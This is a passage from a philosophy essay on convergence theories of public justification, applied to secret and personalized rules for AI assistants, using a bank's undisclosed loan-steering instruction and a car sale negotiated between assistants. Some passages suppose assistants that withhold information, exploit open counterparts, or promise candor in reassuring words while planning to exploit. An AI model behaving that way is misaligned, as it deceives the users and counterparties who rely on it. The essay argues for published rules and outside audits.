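Convergence theorists say little about rules that affect people without requiring anything of them, but their idea of idealization can be extended to cover such rules. A patient whose surgeon tells her about the sponge count still has the same reason to endorse it. Ben welcomes the bank's recommendation because he thinks it is impartial, and he loses that reason if he learns about the instruction.

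Idealization is supposed to remove mistakes like Ben's. A secret rule is therefore justified to a person only if she would still have sufficient reason to endorse it once she knew what it was and how it affected her. This requirement is a form of hypothetical publicity, like Kant's test, so a theorist who drops the publicity condition still has to accept at least this much publicity.

The bank could answer that even an idealized Ben wouldn't know about a confidential instruction, and so would continue to trust the assistant. Moderate idealization adds only information that people can easily obtain, and Ben can't easily find out about the instruction. Billingham leaves "easily" undefined because his own argument doesn't depend on the definition, but any argument about hidden rules depends heavily on it.

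If this answer worked, a company could justify almost any rule by hiding it well enough. Convergence theorists can avoid that result by treating information as easily obtainable when only the rule-maker's secrecy keeps it from people. Ben could read and understand the instruction in a few seconds if the bank showed it to him. The test also requires him to have weighed the instruction, which he can't do without knowing what it is.

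This version of the test is stricter than Kant's. If no other bank would lend to Ben, the bank's instruction would pass Kant's test. But the instruction might still lead him to borrow when he would do better to keep his old car, and the lack of another lender doesn't give him a reason to endorse it.

The convergence version also gives weight to unusual reasons. Suppose Dev values his independence more than his savings, and would rather make his own mistakes than have an assistant protect him from them. If his objection to the extra warnings is intelligible and outweighs his reasons for accepting the policy, the policy isn't justified to him, even if most people would welcome the warnings and Kant's ideal public would approve of them.

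This makes it hard for a company to rely on convergence while keeping its rules secret. Convergence theorists say that people's reasons differ, and Dev's depend on things the company may not know about him. The company therefore may not be able to work out in private whether he would accept a rule, as it could if everyone had the same reasons. In the spirit of Vallier's emphasis on institutions, it could find out by letting people turn a rule off, complain about it or choose between versions. These methods work only if people know about the rule, so the case for publishing rules is stronger when people's reasons are more private.

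That case is weak when nobody could plausibly have a reason to object. An assistant might have a rule to check its arithmetic twice before answering. Like the sponge count, this rule could be justified to everyone even if hardly anyone had heard of it.

### One's own rule and the whole scheme

Step (3) also faces a reply that would apply even if the assistant told each user about their own rules. The convergence literature doesn't discuss per-user rules, so this reply, too, extends that literature.

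Suppose someone accurately describes to each of the four borrowers only the rule that applies to them. Ana is glad that her assistant adds up the total cost and looks for cheaper ways to borrow. Ben learns that his assistant recommends the bank's loans and doesn't discuss other lenders. He thinks that is fair enough in a bank's app, and easier than reading the brochures. Chloe asked for her rule. Dev hesitates, but agrees that someone with his debts could use a warning. Taken alone, each rule seems acceptable to the person it affects.

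Then Ben has lunch with Ana, who mentions that her assistant told her about a credit union. A loan there would cost Ben $900 less than the one he was about to take from his bank. He had assumed that assistants like these couldn't compare lenders, but he learns that his app uses the same model as hers and that the bank has told it not to compare them. His own rule hasn't changed, and he already knew what it said. But he had judged it against having no help at all, and he now sees that he could have had better help.

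Let *rᵢ* again be person *i*'s rule, and let *S* be the scheme made up of all four rules. The separate visits establish, at most, that each person *i* has sufficient reason to endorse *rᵢ*, not that each has sufficient reason to endorse *S*. Ben stops accepting his own rule when he considers *S*.

A company might deny that it has to justify *S* at all. Gaus held that laws should be justified separately when they don't strongly affect one another. People can judge a smoking ban, for example, without considering a corn subsidy. By the same reasoning, rules that do affect one another should be judged together, and an assistant's tailored rules often affect one another. When the system classifies Dev as vulnerable, it moves him from Ana's rule to another, so nobody can evaluate the boundary between the two by looking at only one of the rules. Ben's trust in his assistant also depends partly on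 what people like Ana say about theirs.

Gaus also wanted rules to be broad enough to govern whole classes of behavior, and a rule written for one person may not be. In his later essay *On Theorizing About Public Reason* (2013), Gaus argues that truth in social morality depends on what some collectivity can endorse. Four people who each endorse a different rule haven't endorsed anything as a group. According to *Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus*, he regarded acting solely from a "mere first-personal point of view" as a threat to moral relations between people. Someone who asks only whether his own rule suits him takes roughly that point of view.

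The scheme can be justified without treating everyone alike. Ben might accept a less helpful assistant if the bank explained that profits from its loans pay for the free app, much as people accept more advertisements in a free newspaper. Chloe loses nothing by learning what the assistant told Ana, because she already knew that avoiding interest could cost her more. Dev might agree that people in financial trouble should get stronger warnings than Ana does, but deny that he is one of them. He would then accept the scheme but dispute how the system applied it to him.

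Whether Ben has sufficient reason to accept the scheme also depends on whether the bank would offer an assistant without the instruction. If it wouldn't, he may prefer a biased assistant to none. If it would, he should compare the instruction with the ordinary behavior he would otherwise get, and that comparison gives him good reason to reject the instruction. Since the bank knows which is true and Ben doesn't, the bank should have to show that it wouldn't offer the app without the instruction.

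A further rule, which Schultz-Bergin says most convergence theorists adopt, removes an option if everyone ranks some other option above it. Dev's rule could have two versions, one of which includes a sentence telling him why the assistant is being cautious. Dev would prefer that version, and so would Ana, who might be short of money herself next year. If the warnings work equally well with the explanation and the developer has no good reason to prefer leaving it out, the version without it is removed.

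At lunch, Ben only needed to learn how the assistant treated Ana, not her income, her plans or her reasons for liking it. With four borrowers, he could find this out by asking the other three, but with a million users he would need a general description of how the assistant treats different kinds of people. A public rule schema would provide that description.

### Insincerity and manipulation

If people may accept a rule for different reasons, a company can offer each person the reason most likely to persuade her. An assistant that remembers years of conversations could be very good at this.

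Quong had already raised a general version of this worry about convergence. Suppose Alf and Betty support the same law for different religious reasons. Alf thinks Betty's religion is false, so he doesn't believe she has a good reason to support the law. Quong argues that Alf therefore can't sincerely say the law is justified to her. Betty is in the same position, so neither can sincerely support a law they both want.

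Billingham accepts that citizens owe one another sincerity. He thinks Alf may support a law only if Alf believes his own endorsement of it is justified and doesn't believe the law is unjustifiable to Betty. But he denies that convergence breaks this rule. A man who accepts the authority of the Torah has a reason not to eat pork, and a friend who rejects its authority can see that he does. Aristotle was justified, given his evidence, in believing that the sun orbits the earth, even though he was wrong. Alf can likewise think Betty is mistaken about God and still recognize that, given what she believes, she has a good reason to support the law.

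This is a convincing answer when people disagree about questions that evidence can't easily settle, but it doesn't excuse taking advantage of a plain factual error. Billingham himself says that if Betty accepts a law because of information that Alf knows to be false, Alf manipulates her by presenting the law as justified. By the same reasoning, the bank manipulates Ben if it stays silent when he accepts its recommendation because he thinks the assistant has compared lenders.

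Gaus gave an example of how someone can appeal to a reason they don't share without manipulating anyone. He rejected virtue theory, which bases morality on good character, but he could still point out to a colleague who accepted it that her theory favored one rule about property over another. He would be respecting her ability to reason from her own beliefs. The example is most convincing if the colleague knows that Gaus isn't a virtue theorist.

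Carey, another critic of the demand for shared reasons, requires this kind of openness. *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* explains that, under his principle, anyone who offers a reason for a political proposal must publicly declare whether they believe that it is a public reason and that it is sufficient to justify the proposal. Carey also considers it manipulative to withhold information because it might lead someone to the "wrong" conclusion. On this account, people may use unshared reasons but must disclose more about what they are doing.

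*Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty* rejects Carey's proposal, arguing that honesty isn't enough when officials use political power. All citizens own that power together, and officials hold it in trust, so they owe citizens reasons that everyone can assess. The paper compares an official to the co-owner of a grocery store who spends the store's money on boxes of ice cream because she loves it. Even if her partner likes ice cream too, she has treated shared property as her own.

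The example doesn't quite support the conclusion. Her partner objects because she was pleasing herself with the store's money, not because he can't understand a love of ice cream. A closer parallel would be a co-owner who stocked only kosher food because she sincerely thought this was right for the store, and she would less obviously be disrespecting her partner.

Still, the argument about trusteeship has some force when a government agency uses an assistant to decide benefits claims, because the agency's power belongs to the claimants as much as to anyone else. It has little force against Ben's bank, since Ben doesn't own a share of its app. A theorist could therefore require shared reasons from the agency and accept convergence for the bank.

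Suppose the developer of Dev's assistant tells Dev that the assistant's extra warnings prevent bankruptcies, and tells Chloe that they fit her faith's concern for debtors. Both statements can be true, and the developer need not share Chloe's faith to make the second one honestly. But if the developer tells Dev that it designed the rule only to protect him, and tells investors that it did so to keep people subscribed, it is deceiving at least one of them. Convergence lets people's reasons differ, but they must be reasons for the same rule. If the developer publishes one description of the rule, including its purpose, Dev and the investors can compare it with what they were told.

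### Which parts of publicity convergence can drop

Convergence theorists can drop the requirement that each person's reasons be public. Chloe doesn't have to tell other users why she avoids interest, and Dev doesn't have to say why he wants to make his own mistakes. A public debate about the rule would go better if some people explained their reasons, but the rule can be justified even if they don't.

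Convergence theorists can also give up common knowledge that a rule is justified to everyone, and they probably have to. In *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, Billingham answers an objection from Wall with the example of a law that would make car owners pay for a device that reduces harmful exhaust. One convergence theorist believes every reasonable citizen would accept the law if suitably informed, while another believes the scientific evidence is disputed and some reasonable citizens would still reject it. If a law could be justified only when everyone agreed that it was, disagreements like this would prevent almost all laws from being justified. Billingham concludes that a law can be publicly justified even though some citizens believe it isn't.

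In *Mutual Knowledge of Justice* (2021), Kogelmann argues that social unity is the main reason for wanting citizens to know that everyone accepts the same theory of justice. But such knowledge is hard to produce in practice, and he calls his own proposals for producing it "deeply imperfect". Neufeld would consider the loss of shared reasoning serious, but his objection in *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy* (2018) concerns autonomy and would apply even if every rule were published.

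None of this supports hiding the rule itself. The two theorists who disagree about the exhaust law can argue about it because they both know what it requires. Convergence theorists can drop Rawls's demand that rules be common knowledge, and can leave a rule like the sponge count unpublished. But a rule must be one that each person would have sufficient reason to endorse if she knew about it. When people might reasonably differ, the rule-maker needs to disclose the rule to find out whether they do. People also need to know the general scheme well enough to judge their own place in it.

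On these terms, convergence could justify a good deal of personalization. The friends in Schultz-Bergin's example consider an Indian restaurant where about half the dishes are vegan and the rest contain meat. They have to choose the restaurant together, but each can choose a meal without persuading the others. A specification that lets users set their own preferences works similarly. Ana can keep the default and Chloe can rule out interest, and neither has to accept the other's reasons. But the friends can all read the menu, so users should be able to find out which settings exist and what no setting can change.

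Convergence could also justify a specification that lets the assistant tailor advice to what it infers about a user, if the developer publishes the grounds for different treatment, tells Dev when the assistant has applied them to him and lets him object. Higher-order disclosure would be enough for an operator's minor instructions, as long as customers would have reason to accept them if they saw them. The bank's undisclosed instruction would fail because it depends on Ben's mistake. A specification that gave every user a separate secret rule would also fail, even if each user would have liked her own rule, because nobody could judge the scheme as a whole.

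## Political autonomy and mutual assurance as objections to convergence

Critics of convergence think it matters why people accept a rule, even when everyone can read it and has sufficient reason to accept it. Chloe might accept it because of her religion, for example, and Ana because it saves her money. The critics argue that people who accept their laws on such unrelated grounds aren't governing themselves together and have too little assurance that others will keep to the terms.

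### Weithman on freedom and political autonomy

Paul Weithman (2016), in *Convergence and political autonomy*, accepts that convergence secures one kind of freedom, since a citizen who has sufficient reason of her own to endorse a law is not forced to live by a judgment she rejects. But political autonomy, as Rawls understood it, also requires citizens to give themselves laws together, for reasons that come from their standing as free and equal citizens.

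Weithman describes a society whose members all accept the laws for Christian reasons. Although no one forces them and they share their reasons, they lack political autonomy because they accept the laws as believers and not as citizens. A member who lost her faith would lose her reasons for accepting the laws, but she would be as much a citizen as before. The same argument applies to a society whose members accept the laws for a mixture of Christian, Hindu and libertarian reasons.

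Weithman also thinks citizens need to know about one another's justifications. In his later work, Rawls said that a citizen has a "full justification" of the shared political principles when she fits them into her own religion or philosophy. This differs from the third level of full publicity. On Weithman's reading, these separate justifications become a public justification only when citizens know that everyone has a full justification. This is awkward for convergence theorists, who probably have to give up common knowledge that a law is justified to everyone.

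Neufeld reaches a similar conclusion by adapting the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared intentions, which explains when people's separate actions count as something they do together. For example, two neighbors who each paint one side of a fence may not be painting it together. They are if each intends that they both paint it and fits her plans to the other's. Neufeld calls citizens who make law together in this way a "civic people", and argues that they can't achieve full political autonomy under Gaus's convergence account.

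Convergence theorists can reply that shared reasons may not motivate real people. A devout woman may understand an argument from the equal standing of citizens and still be unmoved by it, while her faith gives her a reason she would make sacrifices for. It seems odd to tell her that she would govern herself more fully by acting on the reason that moves her less. Thrasher and Vallier point out in *The Fragility of Consensus* (2013) that even Rawls's later account of stability depends on citizens finding certain political ideals inspiring.

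Weithman could answer that nobody is asking the woman to give up her faith, since Rawls wanted citizens to have both kinds of reason. That is fair, but it leaves open whether the political reason must motivate her or whether she need only recognize it. If recognition is enough, political autonomy is easy to achieve and not obviously worth much. If the reason must motivate her, many good citizens will fall short. The objection therefore shows that convergence may miss out on a valuable kind of self-government, but not that a law is illegitimate without it.

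The political autonomy objection has limited force against an AI company. Users of a commercial assistant didn't write its rules, so they aren't politically autonomous with respect to those rules, whatever their reasons for accepting them. The objection applies more directly to an agency that decides benefits claims in citizens' name.

### Why people who accept a rule may not follow it

The other, more practical objection is that a person may be glad to follow a rule if other people do, but refuse to be the only one. Wong and Li, in *Talk May Be Cheap, but Deeds Seldom Cheat*, trace the problem to Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts his companions will go after a hare, even though everyone would rather have the stag.

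AI assistants could face the same problem when they negotiate with each other. Suppose Ana is selling her old car to Dev, and each leaves the bargaining to an assistant. An assistant can comply with a norm of open dealing, which means disclosing what it knows and starting from a fair price, or it can hold back. If both comply, they quickly reach a deal worth 3 to each owner. If only one complies, it reveals its owner's position and that owner gets nothing. Holding back is worth 2 to an assistant's owner whatever the other assistant does.

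| | Dev's assistant complies | Dev's assistant holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ana's assistant holds back** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *q* be the probability, in Ana's view, that Dev's assistant will comply. If hers complies, she can expect

3 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 3*q*,

and if hers holds back, she gets 2. Complying is therefore rational only if 3*q* is at least 2, which means that *q* must be at least 2/3.

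Now suppose neither can see the rules that either assistant follows. Ana has no idea how Dev's assistant bargains, so she puts the chance that it will comply at one half. Complying is then worth 1.5 to her, so she tells her assistant to hold back. Dev reasons the same way. Each gets 2 when they could have had 3, even though neither wanted to take advantage of the other and both assistants might have been willing to deal openly.

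Showing Ana the rule for Dev's assistant might not be enough. If the rule is to comply when the other side probably will, she also has to know what Dev's assistant predicts hers will do, which depends on the information it has about her rule. Rawls wanted common knowledge partly to settle doubts of this kind. Thrasher and Vallier deny that assurance requires common knowledge, and Ana's case supports them, since she needs to be only two-thirds confident that Dev's assistant will comply.

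In *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis*, Chung suggests that the problem is trivial among people who all want to cooperate if others do, because one of them can go first. Ana's assistant could mention that the clutch is wearing out. Dev's assistant would then get a higher payoff by answering openly (3) than by holding back (2). This works if Ana knows that Dev's assistant is built to return openness. If its rules are hidden, she can't rule out that it is built to use the information to offer less.

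That possibility also makes the original numbers too optimistic. Wong and Li observe that a hunter who goes after a hare gains nothing by deceiving his companion, whereas a politician often gains by playing dirty against an opponent who plays fair. A car buyer can gain in the same way. If holding back is worth 2.5 against an open assistant and 2 against a guarded one, Ana should comply only if

3*q* ≥ 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

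so she now needs to be 80 percent confident. She also has less reason to believe a promise, because an assistant that planned to exploit her would promise to deal openly too.

### Public reasons as a source of assurance

Weithman and others think that citizens can solve this problem by arguing in shared terms. For example, a legislator who defends a bill by appealing to equal liberty rather than scripture shows the other side that she accepts the common principles and doesn't plan to impose her religion on them. As Thrasher and Vallier describe Weithman's account, this confidence builds over many years, and citizens need to give public reasons only when someone has begun to doubt their commitment to those principles.

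Hadfield and Macedo (2012), in *Rational Reasonableness*, reach much the same view by combining Rawls with rational choice theory. They ask how citizens who support principles that fall short of their own ideals can be confident that others will reciprocate. They answer that a commitment to basing law on shared reasons solves this problem as a matter of common knowledge. According to Chung, they compare public reason to a "common logic", a public standard of right and wrong that lets people with very different private standards recognize the same violations. These people can then enforce the rules among themselves without relying on a central authority.

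A critic replied in *Grounding Public Reasons in Rationality* (2012) with the example of a medical student who makes himself compassionate only as long as compassion serves his own aims. He may treat his patients kindly for years, but they would be right to worry about what he will do when kindness no longer serves those aims. Citizens who adopt shared reasons out of self-interest give one another similarly conditional assurance.

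Thrasher and Vallier raise a more basic problem, which is that anyone can easily recite public reasons, whether or not she means to act on them. Rawls made what people say harder to interpret when he relaxed his rules for political argument. He had once excluded religious arguments from debates about fundamental matters, but later allowed them as long as the speaker offered sufficient public reasons "in due course". Under the later rule, someone who hears a religious argument for restricting abortion can't tell whether the speaker rejects the shared principles or accepts them and is expressing them in religious terms. Returning to the stricter rule would reduce the confusion, but it would also restrict what people may say.

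Thrasher and Vallier support this objection with laboratory evidence, but the evidence is mixed. A review of decades of experiments found that people generally cooperate more when they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. But in some experiments cooperation collapsed after a few players pursued their own gain, and in one it fell when players could send messages before each round. Thrasher and Vallier admit that such experiments tend to use small groups with little at stake. Their comparison with stock-market bubbles, where traders copy one another's mistakes, is weaker still, because a trader can profit from a bubble by selling in time, while a citizen gains nothing from misreading her neighbors.

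Chung's mathematical model gives the objection a firmer basis. Two officials are amending a constitution. One wants a just result if the other does too, but the other might secretly want to impose a religion on everyone. Let *J* be what a reasonable official gains from a just result, let *S* be what she loses if the other official subjugates her, and count what she would gain by dominating him as 1. Chung assumes that *S* is greater than *J* and *J* is greater than 1. She will refuse to cooperate whenever the share of unreasonable officials is above

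(*J* − 1) / (*J* + *S* − 1).

If *J* is 3 and *S* is 4, the threshold is 2/6, so cooperation breaks down once more than a third of officials are unreasonable. Chung proves that the threshold is always below one half and that letting officials exchange public reasons first doesn't help, because unreasonable officials posing as reasonable ones say the same things as everyone else.

Rawls's publicity condition makes it easier to profess a society's principles insincerely, because an impostor can look up the full public case for them. Similarly, once an AI company publishes its rules, any assistant can repeat the approved phrases, so users need evidence that it also follows the rules.

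### Learning another person's moral language

In 2016, Kogelmann and Stephen Stich proposed a more reliable signal based on convergence. A Christian official who wants a Hindu colleague to support a policy could learn enough about Hinduism to show that it supports the policy too. They compare this effort to a blood oath. Someone who only wanted to exploit the colleague would be less likely to make the effort, so the colleague has reason to trust the official. Kogelmann and Stich add that the signal gets stronger as a society becomes more diverse, since there are more doctrines to learn. The diversity that worried Rawls would then help to provide the mutual assurance it threatens.

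Chung finds that this works only under certain conditions. Suppose a society has *N* doctrines and the official doesn't know which one her colleague holds. An effort that costs her *e* gives her a chance of *e*/*N* of learning the right one, so learning all of them costs *N*. An impostor who would gain *H* by winning her colleague's trust can expect

(*e*/*N*) × *H* − *e* = *e* × (*H*/*N* − 1).

An impostor has a reason to learn all *N* doctrines whenever her gain from doing so, *H*, is greater than *N*. With 20 doctrines, an impostor who stands to gain 12 won't bother to study, but one who stands to gain 30 will learn all 20, so her fluency isn't evidence of good faith. Chung shows that distrust can persist even when *H* is small enough to deter impostors, because nobody has a reason to acquire fluency if nobody treats it as a sign of good faith. The signal can also fail when people do rely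 on it, since a sincere official may not learn the right doctrine.

None of these writers considers whether the signal still works when an AI assistant can explain a policy in Christian, Hindu or libertarian terms within seconds for anyone who asks.

Chung's model suggests that it does. If studying costs *c* times as much as before, an impostor gains by pretending whenever *H* is greater than *cN*. If an assistant reduces the cost to a hundredth, *cN* is only 0.2 with 20 doctrines. Chung assumes that every impostor stands to gain more than 1, so all of them would pretend. Greater diversity would hardly help, because deterring the impostor who stands to gain 12 would now require at least 1,200 doctrines.

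A polished letter that appeals to the reader's deepest values used to suggest that the writer had taken some trouble to understand her. Now that an assistant can write such a letter, its fluency is no longer evidence of good faith. The explanation itself may still be useful. If an assistant shows a Hindu official that her own tradition supports a policy, she has learned something about the policy, whoever sent the message and however much effort it took. On the convergence view, a reason counts even if nobody worked hard to find it. Effort would still be evidence of good faith where people can see it, for example in a conversation without devices or in years spent among members of another faith.

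The same ability could make things worse for Ana when she sells her car. If Dev's assistant knows she values candor, it can promise her candor in the words she finds reassuring. Since every assistant can do this, she should give the promise very little weight.

### Deeds and traffic lights

Wong and Li think critics of public reason have concentrated too much on talk. They believe officials gain one another's trust through a long record of civic deeds, such as listening to opponents, admitting weaknesses in their own arguments and even helping the other side improve its case. When the US Supreme Court ended the Virginia Military Institute's exclusion of women in 1996, Justice Antonin Scalia gave Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg an early copy of his dissent so that she could answer it in her majority opinion. He gave up little by doing this because his side had already lost, but his colleagues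 reported similar conduct throughout his career.

They also cite an experiment by the economists Gary Charness and Brit Grosskopf, in which 144 people played ten rounds of a stag hunt with changing partners. When players could announce their intentions but didn't find out what their partners had done, both hunted the stag 49 percent of the time. When they did find out, the figure rose to 79 percent. Seeing whether people kept their word made their announcements more believable. The experiment was simpler than politics, because a player either hunts the stag or doesn't, while officials may disagree about whether an opponent has acted reasonably.

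An assistant could build up a record too, but tailoring makes that record weaker evidence of how it will treat a particular person. If Ana could see that Dev's assistant had dealt openly with the last 500 sellers, she might well be 80 percent confident that it would do so again. But those sellers may all have been experienced, and the assistant may still withhold information from Ana because it infers that she is in a hurry. To apply the record to her own case, she would have to know what the assistant's behavior depends on, which again calls for a public rule schema.

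Thrasher and Vallier would rather reduce people's dependence on signals from one another. In their example, drivers at an intersection without signs have to coordinate by flashing their lights and catching one another's eye. A traffic light makes this unnecessary, because each driver does best by following it as long as the others do, and she doesn't need to know anything about their characters. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and they call the public signal that coordinates everyone's choices a choreographer. Thrasher and Vallier argue that laws and court rulings do the same for citizens, who can rely on public rules without knowing one another's reasons for following them.

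They concede that giving up public rationales may weaken fellow feeling among citizens, but deny that it makes society less stable. Their argument supports keeping reasons private and rules public, because a traffic light works only if drivers on both roads can see it. Ana and Dev would similarly need a published bargaining standard that both assistants follow, perhaps one that requires disclosure of known defects and limits how much each side may conceal. An outside auditor would have to confirm that the assistants follow it, since Ana can't watch Dev's assistant herself.

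People can therefore have some assurance even if they don't share reasons for the rules, but they have very little if they don't know what the rules are. So the assurance objection is less damaging to convergence theorists than to a company that wants to use their theory to defend secrecy.

### Smaller groups with different principles

A society whose members disagree about justice might still want the unity and self-government that Rawls hoped for. *Justice, Diversity, and the Well-Ordered Society* (Kogelmann 2017) argues that such a society cannot be well-ordered as Rawls defined it, and looks for a replacement that serves the purposes he had in mind.

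The shorter essay *Thinking Small about the Ideal Society* sets out two options. A society could keep one conception of justice even though many citizens reject it. Citizens would know why their laws exist, but those who favored another conception would lose every time and live under laws they wouldn't have given themselves. Or the society could let interest groups bargain over each law, in which case nobody could easily tell why the laws turned out as they did.

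Kogelmann prefers to divide the society into smaller political units, each with its own public principles. Economists and political scientists call this arrangement polycentric. Egalitarians could live under one scheme of redistribution and libertarians under another, somewhat as American states set their own criminal laws and welfare policies. People would never sort themselves perfectly, so he claims only that these units would come closer to being well ordered than a single centralized state could. More people would live under principles they accept and would know that most of their neighbors accept them too.

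Kogelmann writes about governments, but groups of AI users could try something similar. Suppose Chloe's religious community adopts a specification for a financial assistant. It rules out loans with interest, requires the assistant to say how much more the alternatives cost, and lets members vote on changes. The community publishes the text and discusses it every year. Chloe would know the rules, know that other members accept them, and have a say in them, which is much more than a private setting gives her. Weithman might point out that this is a small version of his Christian society, whose members accept their rules as believers and not as citizens. That matters much less for a voluntary group that can't tax or imprison anyone than it would for a state.

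To qualify, a group of users would need written principles its members can read, a reasonable way to change them and a real chance to leave. Leaving could be hard for someone whose family and friends all belong to Chloe's community, even if switching assistants takes a minute. People who only share a subscription plan wouldn't qualify. They may get the same version of a model, but they haven't agreed on any principles and mostly don't know what rules they share.

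These groups would also differ from towns and states in having no territory, so their members would constantly deal with outsiders. If Chloe's assistant bargained with Ana's, the two might follow different specifications, and the assurance problem would arise again between their groups. The groups would need some common rules, such as a ban on lying about prices, and each would have to let outsiders see the parts of its specification that affect them.

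A company might go further and treat each user as a group of one. Everyone in Dev's group would then accept its principles, and the company could claim to run a million well-ordered societies. But principles of justice settle how people who disagree will live together. A group of one has no disagreement to settle and nobody to assure, so its unanimity has no value. Dev also lacks political autonomy, because he has no fellow citizens with whom to make the rule, and the company made it without telling him. Even if he wrote every word himself, his rule would affect people outside his group. When his assistant made an offer for the car, Ana would still have to guess whether to trust it.
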